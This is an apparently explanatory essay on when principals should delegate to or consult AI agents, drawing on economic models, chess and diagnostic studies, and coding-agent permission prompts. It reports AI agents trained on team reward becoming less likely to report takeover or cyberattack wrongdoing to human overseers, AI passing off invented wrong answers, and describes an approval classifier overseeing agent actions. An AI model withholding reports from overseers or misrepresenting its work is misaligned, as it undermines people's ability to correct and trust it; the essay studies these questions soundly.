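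Their reason for handing over formal authority as well is that an agent who can't be overruled has more incentive to investigate, which matters for employees and perhaps less for AI systems. Keeping formal authority can also reduce communication, because an agent whose aims differ widely from the principal's may withhold information that the principal could use to overrule it. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI in management, argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Some firms are designed to avoid this problem, with knowledge hierarchies that pass only the hardest questions upwards.

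### Managers in the laboratory

In experiments, few managers delegate as readily as Dessein's result suggests. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had 466 people in Amsterdam play managers and workers. The manager had to choose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, project B paid each of them 80, and project C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager could either hear a message from the worker and then decide, or let the worker decide, with or without first ruling out some projects.

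When managers had to delegate, they allowed 2.6 projects on average if interests agreed 75% of the time, 1.9 at 60% and 1.7 at 40%, which fits the theory. But when managers were free to choose, they delegated in only 37%, 35% and 29% of cases respectively, and the trend was not statistically significant. When the only alternative to listening was to let the worker choose freely, managers did so in 15% of cases at 60% agreement and in 6% at 40%.

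The managers had some reason to be cautious. In the earlier rounds, where the researchers imposed either listening or delegating, listening earned managers significantly more at the middle level of agreement, but the two did not differ significantly at the other levels. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the managers'. When interests conflicted, workers admitted it, openly or tacitly, in at most 12% of cases.

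Theory can account for part of this. At 60% agreement, letting the worker choose freely gives the manager an average payoff of 60, and ruling out project C raises this to 70. But in one equilibrium where the worker sends messages and the manager decides, the manager gets 75. There, a manager who hears that C is best chooses A instead about a third of the time. This unpredictability discourages the worker from always claiming C when their interests conflict, and a manager who has delegated the decision can't use it.

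Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) concluded in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, an earlier report on the first half of the experiment, that neither honest workers nor credulous managers explained why the messages were so informative. The later paper gives credulity a modest role. If a few managers believe whatever they hear, even a calculating worker gains by telling the truth whenever interests agree. An aversion to lying would also encourage truthful messages. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines communication when misreporting is costly to the sender. Such costs can make communication more attractive relative to delegation. If training gives AI agents a strong enough aversion to false statements, a principal may therefore have less reason to delegate.

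The server agent always wants a little too much, so the principal has reason to doubt every precise report it sends. The workers in Amsterdam had a conflict of interest only in some situations, so most of their messages were credible. Whether a principal should delegate or listen therefore depends on how an AI agent is misaligned. A constant bias favours delegation with a cap, while occasional conflicts that only the agent can recognise leave more room for talk.

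### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI

A principal may not know how large an AI system's bias is or what pattern it follows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in the principal's decision about whether to delegate. The principal weighs an agent's accuracy, its values and its reach, meaning the problems and actions it has access to.

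They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only under very strict conditions. The principal would have to adopt the agent's preferences between actions after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. For a limited class of decisions, the agent only has to do better on average than the principal would, and a capable agent can do so despite considerable misalignment.

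An agent's better information may not be enough to justify delegating to it. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and always opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that the box does not contain, but he overvalues every payoff by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half. If he decides, Alice earns about 1.92 on average, so she should keep this decision. Bob falls further behind on Herrmann and colleagues' score, which also penalises missed gains.

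In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach five kinds of box instead of three. Her average payoff is 0.67 if she decides and 1.9 if he does, so she would gain even if he kept 1 each time for himself. More reach can also do harm, because it gives an agent access to worse options too. An owner who caps what the server agent may rent limits its reach. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned and limits the information it may use, rather than its reach. A designer who forbids the AI to use any information is in effect leaving the decision to a person.

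Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could also learn which decisions to delegate by handing some over and comparing the results. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise. An owner can learn from a few oversized server bills, but has to decide without a trial whether the agent may delete the customer database.

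## Firms in which the machine knows more than the manager

Companies had to ration questions long before they had AI agents. Junior lawyers have to ask for enough help to avoid losing cases, but not so much that the senior lawyer has no time for other work. Garicano (2000) showed in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* that a hierarchy is a natural response when it is difficult to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the common and easy problems and pass the exceptions to specialists who know more.

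### How many workers one expert can serve

Suppose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a worker with knowledge z can solve those up to difficulty z. Each worker takes on one problem a day and asks an expert about any that prove too hard. A question takes a share h of the expert's day, whether or not the expert knows the answer. A group of n workers asks n(1 − z) questions a day on average, so the expert's day is full when

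h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1/(h(1 − z))

With h = 0.2, the expert can serve 10 workers at z = 0.5 and 50 workers at z = 0.9. The expert answers five questions a day in both cases, but each worker asks one question every two days at z = 0.5 and one every ten days at z = 0.9.

The arrangement can raise output substantially. Ten workers with knowledge z = 0.5 and an expert with z = 0.9 solve 9 problems a day together, compared with 5.9 if all eleven worked separately.

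The formula treats h as fixed, but the problems that defeat a better worker may take longer to explain. If each question at z = 0.9 takes the expert a whole day instead of a fifth of a day, the expert can again serve only 10 workers. A more capable worker asks fewer questions but doesn't necessarily take up less of the expert's time.

People in such a firm take their questions to whoever knows more, regardless of rank. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, gives the examples of hospital residents who ask attending physicians and line workers who ask engineers. The person who knows more often ranks higher too, but a resident would take a diagnostic question to the attending physician even though the hospital's finance director may outrank them both. By the same logic, if a machine knows more than its manager, the manager asks the machine. This doesn't depend on the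 conflict of interest that makes delegation attractive in Dessein's model, since everyone here is honest and wants the problem solved.

### When the worker is a machine

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to an economy of such firms. All the agents have the same knowledge, and each can work alone, work with an expert's help, or answer human workers' questions. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so human time limits how much people and agents can work together.

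Suppose an agent with knowledge z asks a person with knowledge s. It asks only about problems harder than z, and the person can solve those up to s. The chance that the person can help is therefore

(s − z)/(1 − z)

as long as s is greater than z. If s is less than z, the chance is zero. Every problem that stops the agent is harder than z, and the person can't solve anything harder than s. The person would still spend a fifth of a day on each question before giving up.

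The table shows this for a person with s = 0.9 and h = 0.2, who could solve 0.9 problems a day working alone.

| Agent's knowledge | Agents one person can serve | Chance the person can help | Problems solved per day by answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 80% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.88 | 42 | 17% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

At 0.88 the agent still knows less than the person, but the person would already do slightly better working alone. In the last row, the span formula allows one person to take questions from 100 agents but the person can't help any of them, so a wide span is not evidence that the supervision is useful.

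This result is harsher than the one for a weaker adviser whose errors are independent of the agent's. That adviser was sometimes right when the agent was wrong, although the agent couldn't tell when. When problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, the less knowledgeable party never solves one that the other can't.

In the economy as a whole, Ide and Talamàs find that nobody who knows less than the AI works as an expert. The effect on everyone else depends on how good the AI is. "Basic" AI knows as much as someone who would have been a worker before AI arrived. It makes routine labour cheap, which raises the demand for people to handle exceptions, so the best human workers become experts. The most knowledgeable experts switch to helping AI agents, and the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable experts than before. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in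 investment banking, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over some of their tasks.

"Advanced" AI, which has the knowledge of a former expert, moves people in the opposite direction. The least knowledgeable experts return to routine work, while the least knowledgeable workers start asking the AI for help. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper calculates who gains when human knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5. AI with knowledge 0.425 raises the pay of people above 0.48. AI with knowledge 0.85 raises the pay of people below 0.63, who can ask it cheaply, and of people above 0.95, who can answer its questions, but people between 0.63 and 0.95 lose. As the AI's knowledge rises from 0.425 to 0.85, the share of people who know more than it does falls from 57.5% to 15%.

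If AI can only assist, whether for technical or legal reasons, people do all the production work, and those with the least knowledge take their questions to the AI. These people gain more than they would from autonomous AI, while the most knowledgeable gain less. Total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. Garicano argues that this restriction matters most once computing power is so plentiful that it is free. Autonomous AI that surpasses nearly everyone would then leave people with nothing to contribute, whereas under the restriction everyone would work with the AI and earn about the same.

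An assist-only rule keeps people in the work even if they know less than the machine, because the machine can't proceed without them. The rule reduces output, so a firm that is free to choose would have a reason to drop it.

### When knowing is cheaper than asking

The agents in these calculations have fixed knowledge, but a firm can also pay for more knowledge to avoid questions. In Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, a firm chooses how much its workers should know. Its experts know everything, and each question takes t units of an expert's time, where one unit is the time a worker needs for one problem.

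The firm pays w for a person's time and ½kx² for knowledge x, so each further bit of knowledge is more expensive than the last. Making a worker slightly more knowledgeable costs kx per unit of added knowledge and saves (w + ½k)t in payments to experts. The firm should stop when the two are equal, at

x = t(k + 2w)/(2k)

This reaches 1 when t = 2k/(k + 2w). If questions take longer than that, knowing how to solve even the hardest problems costs less than asking about them, so the firm hires workers who know everything and needs no experts.

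In their illustrations, Xu and colleagues set k to 0.8 and w to 0.25, which puts the threshold at 1.23. Consultation would disappear only if answering a question took an expert 23% longer than a worker needs for a whole problem. If answering takes half as long as a problem, workers should know how to handle 41% of problems and ask about the other 59%.

Human knowledge is expensive because each person has to acquire it separately, while a trained model can be copied. If the worker is a machine whose knowledge costs a tenth as much, and the human expert's pay stays the same, the threshold falls from 1.23 to 0.12. Asking the expert is then too expensive even if a question takes only an eighth of the time needed for a problem. The expert still knows every answer, and the firm stops asking only because it can get the same answers more cheaply from the machine.

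A worker in Garicano's firm also knows when to ask, because failing to solve a problem is obvious. Xu and colleagues emphasise that generative AI produces wrong answers that look right. Suppose an agent with z = 0.9 passes on only half the problems it can't solve and invents answers to the rest. With h = 0.2, one expert can then serve 100 agents instead of 50. This looks like an improvement, but 5% of all problems get wrong answers that nobody notices.

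Their firm therefore has human workers check everything the AI produces. Suppose the AI handles half the tasks and gets 10% of them wrong, checking a task takes half as long as doing it, and redoing a wrong one takes 80% as long. The firm still needs 79% of the human working time it needed before it used the AI. The workers also have to know at least as much as the AI about the tasks it handles, or they couldn't recognise its errors. As the AI takes on harder tasks, the firm has to hire more knowledgeable people to check them.

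This requirement is a problem when the manager knows less than the agent. The agent gains nothing by asking the manager for help with hard problems, and the manager can't catch its mistakes on them. The firm in the model avoids this by hiring better-informed people, which is possible only while such people exist.

### A limit on how little attention each agent needs

Each agent takes up h(1 − z) of an expert's time. As z approaches 1 this falls toward zero, and one person could in principle look after any number of agents. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, examines what happens if the time per worker can't fall below some floor f. The cost of supervising one worker is

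c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

where c₀ is the cost without AI, K is the firm's stock of AI that reduces routine coordination, and γ measures how effective it is. A manager can supervise 1/c workers. Without a floor, this number grows without limit as K rises, but with a floor it can never exceed 1/f. The table uses c₀ = 0.2.

| γK | Span without a floor | Span with f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
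| 9 | 50 | 26 |
| 99 | 500 | 46 |
| 999 | 5,000 | just under 50 |

The floor represents consequential decisions at points where work could go in very different directions and nobody can easily try out the alternatives first. In Farach's example, AI writes a newspaper's short everyday items, while an editor still decides whether to publish a contested story. Farach also cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly at 62.3% of such points when the work so far contained the deciding evidence, but at only 21.0% when finding that evidence required substantial further work.

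Farach assumes the floor without measuring it, and the benchmark doesn't measure it either. It would also take a separate test to learn whether the same cost structure applies to a person who supervises AI agents rather than employees. Better AI could lower the floor, for example by making it easier to try several alternatives in parallel and compare the results. But some of the floor may reflect accountability instead of ability. If the editor has to approve contested stories because the editor answers for them, a better drafting tool doesn't remove that duty.

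A floor doesn't guarantee that the consultation takes place. At f = 0.02, a firm with 1,000 agents needs 20 people to make the decisions that can't be left to the agents. If it employs only one, either 950 agents must stand idle or agents will make most of those decisions themselves. Firms will be more tempted to let them as agents become cheaper.

### Agents that learned to organise themselves

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a small company whose agents worked out their own lines of communication. A chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents were copies of the same model, and they shared files and a message board. The training rewarded them for their joint result within a time limit, without assigning credit to individual agents.

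Early in training, every specialist in the typical company reported to the chief executive. Later, chief executives increasingly hired a lead, such as a lead engineer, whose work the other specialists extended. In 15 environments where the task was to build software, leads rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. Specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The chief executive read the lead's record 25 times as often as the other specialists' records, and looked at those specialists 89% less than in teams without a lead.

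Zarov and colleagues found that coordination rose from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight, a 2.5-fold increase. If every agent had to talk to every other, the share of time each spent on coordination would be proportional to n − 1, where n is the number of agents, and would rise eightfold from two agents to nine. If messages followed the branches of a tree, the share would be proportional to (n − 1)/n and would rise 1.8-fold, which is much closer to the measured increase.

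But a wheel is also a tree, and nine agents need eight links in either arrangement, so the change to a hierarchy didn't reduce the number of links. It seems mainly to have saved the chief executive's attention, much as Garicano's hierarchy saves the expert's.

The leads spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, such as answering questions or summarising other agents' work, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and they did twice as much production work. The others could learn what they needed by reading the lead's record, which took none of the lead's time. In the span formula, h is close to zero for such an exchange, so one lead can serve many colleagues. A human principal leaves no such complete record, so an agent that wants to know what the principal thinks often has to interrupt them.

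The agents all had the same underlying model, so the leads can't have started out knowing more than the others. They knew more about the program because they had written much of it. Here too, attention went to the agents who knew more, though their advantage was knowledge of one piece of work and not general ability. A principal may have the same kind of advantage over a far more capable agent in matters the principal has dealt with personally.

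Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, as did those that coordinated a great deal. The best share of time to spend coordinating rose from 5–15% in small teams to 15–20% in large ones.

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model at several points in training on three scenarios in which an agent could report wrongdoing to human overseers. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harm, but in two scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they became persistently less likely to report it. In the third, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, the agents kept messaging their colleagues because those messages, unlike messages to people, helped the team earn its reward.

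### When people know other things

In nearly all the firm models so far, knowledge lies on one scale, so a less knowledgeable manager is useless. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) has two kinds of knowledge, and solving a problem takes enough of both. The machine is better at one kind and the person at the other. The machine tries each problem first and refers the ones it can't solve to the person, who needs as much time for a referral as for a new problem.

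Asking is then worthwhile if the person is more likely to solve a problem the machine has failed at than a problem picked at random. One of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples is equivalent to having 1,000 problems, of which both the machine and the person can solve 100, only the machine can solve 300, only the person can solve 200, and neither can solve 400. The machine solves 400 and refers the other 600 to the person, who solves 200 of them, or 33%. The person would solve only 30% of problems picked at random, so asking is worthwhile even though the machine solves more problems overall.

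If the machine improves at what the person does best, it needs help less often, but the person can solve a larger share of the problems it refers. With one set of numbers that fits the example, the machine refers 294 problems instead of 600, and the person solves 106 of them, or 36%. The success rate rises because the machine now also solves many problems that it used to refer and the person could not solve. With slightly different numbers, the success rate falls to 31%.

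In the favourable case, the person's contribution to the joint total drops from 200 problems to 106, but each hour of their time becomes more valuable. Researchers often measure what people add by comparing a human–AI team with the AI alone. A firm that relied on this comparison would see the human contribution nearly halve, and might stop consulting the person just as the questions put to them were getting better.

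One of the two kinds of knowledge can be an understanding of what the principal wants. Suppose each task requires this understanding and technical skill, and the difficulties of the two parts are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. The agent's skill is 0.95 and its understanding is 0.8, so it can complete 76 tasks in 100 alone. The principal's skill is 0.3, but they always know what they want.

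The principal would complete only 6 of the other 24 tasks if they had to take them over, but 19 succeed if the principal just tells the agent what they want and the agent does the technical work. Ide and Talamàs call this combination knowledge integration and suggest that it is difficult for current AI. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that AI tools tend to succeed or fail outright, leaving no partial progress for others to build on. The principal's wishes should usually be easier to pass on than half a proof, because they may fit into a sentence.

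| Agent's skill | Agent's understanding of wishes | Tasks needing help, out of 100 | Solved with the principal's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 (49%) |

In the middle row, the agent's technical advantage over the principal has grown, and every question now leads to a finished task. In the last row, the agent has instead become better at guessing what the principal wants, and far fewer answers help. Ide and Talamàs prove that, in general, when the two kinds of knowledge combine perfectly, the person's time becomes more valuable as the machine improves at what it already does better, and less valuable as it improves at what the person does better.

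The effects of a growing capability gap therefore depend heavily on what the agent gets better at. An agent that surpasses its principal at engineering still has reason to ask about exceptions that depend on a preference it can't predict. But it could still stop asking if turning a technical impasse into a question the principal can answer takes too much effort. In the first row, 5 of the 24 questions are wasted because the agent lacked technical skill. If the agent could tell which kind of knowledge it lacked, it could ask only the other 19.

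None of these models accounts for permission. They all count a problem as solved if someone finds the answer, so a manager who contributes no knowledge contributes nothing. But if a firm requires the manager's approval before anyone deletes the customer database, the agent has a reason to ask even if the manager knows less than it does about everything involved.

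## Chess and medicine: what a weaker human adds to a stronger machine

A person who knows less than a machine can still help if the two know different things, although the simplest models of the firm treat that person as useless. Chess offers a practical test, because people have played alongside chess programs, called engines, since the 1990s. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by the end of 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer had beaten his successor, Vladimir Kramnik.

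### Amateurs who beat grandmasters

Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine but chooses the moves. Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, also allows teams and any form of consultation within the time limit. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs won the first PAL/CSS freestyle tournament in June 2005. Steven Cramton, with a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, with a rating of 1398, used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. A player rated 800 points below an opponent would normally score about one point in a hundred games.

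In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov attributed the win to the pair's skill at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with machines and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their machines less well. On this account, the amateurs decided where the machines should spend their time and contributed very little chess knowledge.

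One tournament isn't enough to tell whether the result came from good process or luck. But the machines with little human help did badly. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, two versions of the Hydra supercomputer failed to get through the main tournament, and only the larger one, which had some human intervention, ever had a chance of qualifying.

Two years later, machines were closer to the best teams of people and engines. Mission Control, a 32-processor computer playing on its own, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came sixth in the ten-player final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich was the first to win the title twice (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).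 So in 2007 the best teams could still finish ahead of a strong engine, but most entrants couldn't.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who had just won the 32nd world championship, uses examples from his own games to describe what was left for the human player to do.

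In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the opponent could hold the resulting endgame by blockading the dark squares, so he chose a different move that led to a winning endgame. The difference lay too far ahead for the engines to find. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening move that at first appears to lose a piece. He calls it human-inspired and computer-confirmed. The engine couldn't find the move but could check it, so the human's suggestion was useful even though the engine was the much stronger player.

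The engines then improved. In the world championship final, Edwards tried to lure an opponent's pawn forward with a four-step plan. Getting the pawn as far as he did took 37 moves. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player may claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried another route, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

Hans Berliner won the 5th World Correspondence Chess Championship with twelve more wins than losses, while Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. A commenter in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* noticed that nobody had won or lost more than two games except the player in last place. The commenter checked a couple of that player's losses with an engine and found the final positions even, so those losses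 probably had little to do with chess either. Edwards writes that by 2023 strong events regularly ended without a single win, and the federation was considering a new tiebreaker.

The draws in these games don't show that the human now adds nothing. Both sides have a human and an engine, and two people who each improved their engine's play by the same amount would draw just as often. Chess also seems to have a limit, because a better move can't change the result once an engine no longer makes losing mistakes. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, who already thought that correct play by both sides should end in a draw.

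The asking condition depends on the result of the game. If the engine would draw without help, a person who spends a month finding a slightly better move that still leads to a draw has not improved the result.

### Worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave them 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

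Their measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The average was −0.23, so on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better party. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

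Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

The hotel example also shows how demanding the comparison is. People with the AI did 14 points better than people without it, but the experiment still counts as a loss because the AI alone did better. That is the right comparison for someone who could let the AI decide. It is less useful to someone who doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, or who has to keep a person in charge for legal reasons.

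The measure is also slightly unfair to the combination, because it compares the combination with whichever party scored higher. If a person and an AI are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This matters most when the two are close, so it probably explains little of the −0.54. A larger problem is that nearly all the experiments used systems far weaker than today's. And the measure doesn't count time, so a combination that is just as accurate but twice as fast gets no credit.

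### Overriding advice and weighing it

In nearly all of these experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. By contrast, an agent that consults its principal about a fact receives the reply and can still keep its own answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent. Then only the AI is right in 18% of cases, and only the person in 8%. A person who sticks to their own answer in half of the disagreements will be right 85% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as with the hotel reviews.

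The person can do better than 90%, but only by overriding selectively. They have to reject the AI's advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right, by a factor of more than 18/8, or 2.25. For an AI that is right with probability p and a person who is right with probability q, the factor is

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

If the AI improves to 99% and the person stays at 80%, it rises to about 25. The person would then need to be extremely good at recognising bad advice, but would get very little practice at it.

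Some advice is easy to check. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms got worse after treatment. The doctors suspected the medication, while the AI suggested that a history of lupus could explain the decline. A doctor who wouldn't have thought of lupus can still look for it in the records. But when the advice rests on a faint pattern in a hundred measurements, the doctor has little to check it against except their own less accurate opinion.

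### Doctors with and without the machine

Google's 2025 results for its diagnostic model AMIE closely fit the older pattern. On 302 difficult published cases, the model's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one 59% of the time. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in just over a third of cases when they worked unaided, 44% when they could use internet search, and 52% when they could use AMIE. So the model helped doctors more than search did, but doctors using it still did worse than the model alone.

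The gap has since grown. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its MAI-DxO system diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

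The AI and the individual physicians were scored separately, so the results measure the capability gap but not what either would add to the other. The doctors also could not consult specialist colleagues, whereas MAI-DxO combines several AI agents that discuss the case somewhat like a panel of doctors, as WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) explains. An AI that can get a second opinion from another AI in seconds has less reason to wait for one from a person.

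Still, the scores give some idea of what a doctor with a veto would have to achieve. The table assumes that both scores apply to the same cases and that errors are independent.

| Cases | Only the AI is right | Only the doctor is right | How much more readily the doctor must override wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 53% | 6% | 8.7 times |
| Emergency | 42% | 9% | 4.5 times |

Even someone who could always tell whether the AI or the doctors were right would raise accuracy on the very hard cases only from 83% to 89%. If the doctors tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, which seems likely, the possible gain is smaller.

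A second *Science* study, from April 2026, has the same limitation. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a blinded second opinion. Nobody had to make a decision in real time or manage a patient.

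Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports more encouraging results, based on over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Doctors and language models diagnosed the cases independently, and the researchers combined their answers by a rule, so neither made the final decision. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of error. Adding just one person to a group of models helped.

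A less accurate adviser can't improve a choice between two options when either mistake would be equally bad, but can improve a diagnosis. A diagnosis has hundreds of possible answers, and two parties who err independently will rarely choose the same wrong one. Suppose the AI puts the chance of disease A at 40%, disease B at 35% and everything else at 25%. It asks a doctor who is right 36% of the time and who wrongly names B in 5% of the cases where the patient has something else. If the doctor says B, the chance of B rises from 35% to about 80% by Bayes' rule. The AI should then change its answer from A to B, even though its first guess was more likely to be right than the doctor is on average.

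If the AI had started with 83% for A and 5% for B, the same reply would have left A well ahead. A weaker adviser is therefore worth asking mainly when the machine is uncertain between several answers, provided it can detect that uncertainty. The Max Planck study used models of GPT-4's generation, and a stronger model will presumably be uncertain less often.

Working together can have benefits other than accuracy. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. In that arrangement, the doctor consults the machine, and the time saved is the doctor's, which is scarcer than the machine's.

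Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. The study will again compare physicians with the machine instead of letting them work together. But since both will assess the same patients, the researchers could calculate how often a physician's diagnosis was right when MAI-DxO's was wrong.

### What only the patient can answer

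Whether a chess position is won, drawn or lost, and whether a patient has lupus, are facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. Evidence from chess and medicine therefore shows what people contribute as sources of facts, specifically through their expert judgment. It shows little about the role of a principal's wishes, and nothing about permission.

In medicine the principal is the patient, and outperforming doctors doesn't make the machine any less dependent on the patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the AI or the doctor starts with a short summary of the case and must ask a "gatekeeper" model for everything else, from symptoms to test results. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO reached its score by asking good questions. A better diagnostician may need fewer questions, but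 it can't work out when the pain started from medical knowledge alone.

The benchmark adds up the price of each test the AI orders, but it includes no patient who can refuse one. A real patient might turn down a biopsy because they would decline treatment whatever the result.

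## Permission prompts in coding agents and the cost of attentive review

A programmer who works with a coding agent may have to consent to dozens or hundreds of commands a day, whereas a patient consents to a biopsy once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs programs and sends data over the network from the user's computer. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before most of these actions until the user clicked "approve". These permission prompts are consultation in the full sense, because a refusal stops the action. Figures that Anthropic published several times during 2026 show how users and the company dealt with the effort of answering the prompts.

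### What users did when they could choose

Users can switch the prompts off for a whole session. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

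Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction, and the default setting pushed every newcomer toward permission prompts.

A drawback of the change is that an interruption may come after the action, whereas a prompt comes before it. That hardly matters for a file edit, which the user can undo, but it matters for an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions of agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask 8 times per 1,000 actions, provided that those 8 could be identified reliably.

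Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the efficiency argument, which predicts that people will help less as their help adds less. But greater capability was probably not the only reason the agent worked more independently. Across all users, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within about three months, and they grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Users seem to have been learning to trust models that could already do more than users had allowed.

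Claude Code itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Complex tasks take the longest to explain, but they also leave more ways to misread what the user wants, so the answer is more useful. An agent that stopped asking whenever questions took more effort would be expected to ask least about complex tasks. In 35% of its stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, in another 13% it asked about a vague request, and in only 11% it asked for approval.

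This counts against the idea that an agent stops consulting its principal as soon as the work gets demanding. It doesn't show that a more capable Claude would keep asking as often about the same task, because the comparison is between tasks, not models. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous, so how often it asks partly reflects the company's choice.

Nobody can approve every step of a task with thousands of steps, and step-by-step supervision shrank as tasks became harder. In the agents built by other companies, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

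### A machine that answers for the user

By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's alternative, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide again.

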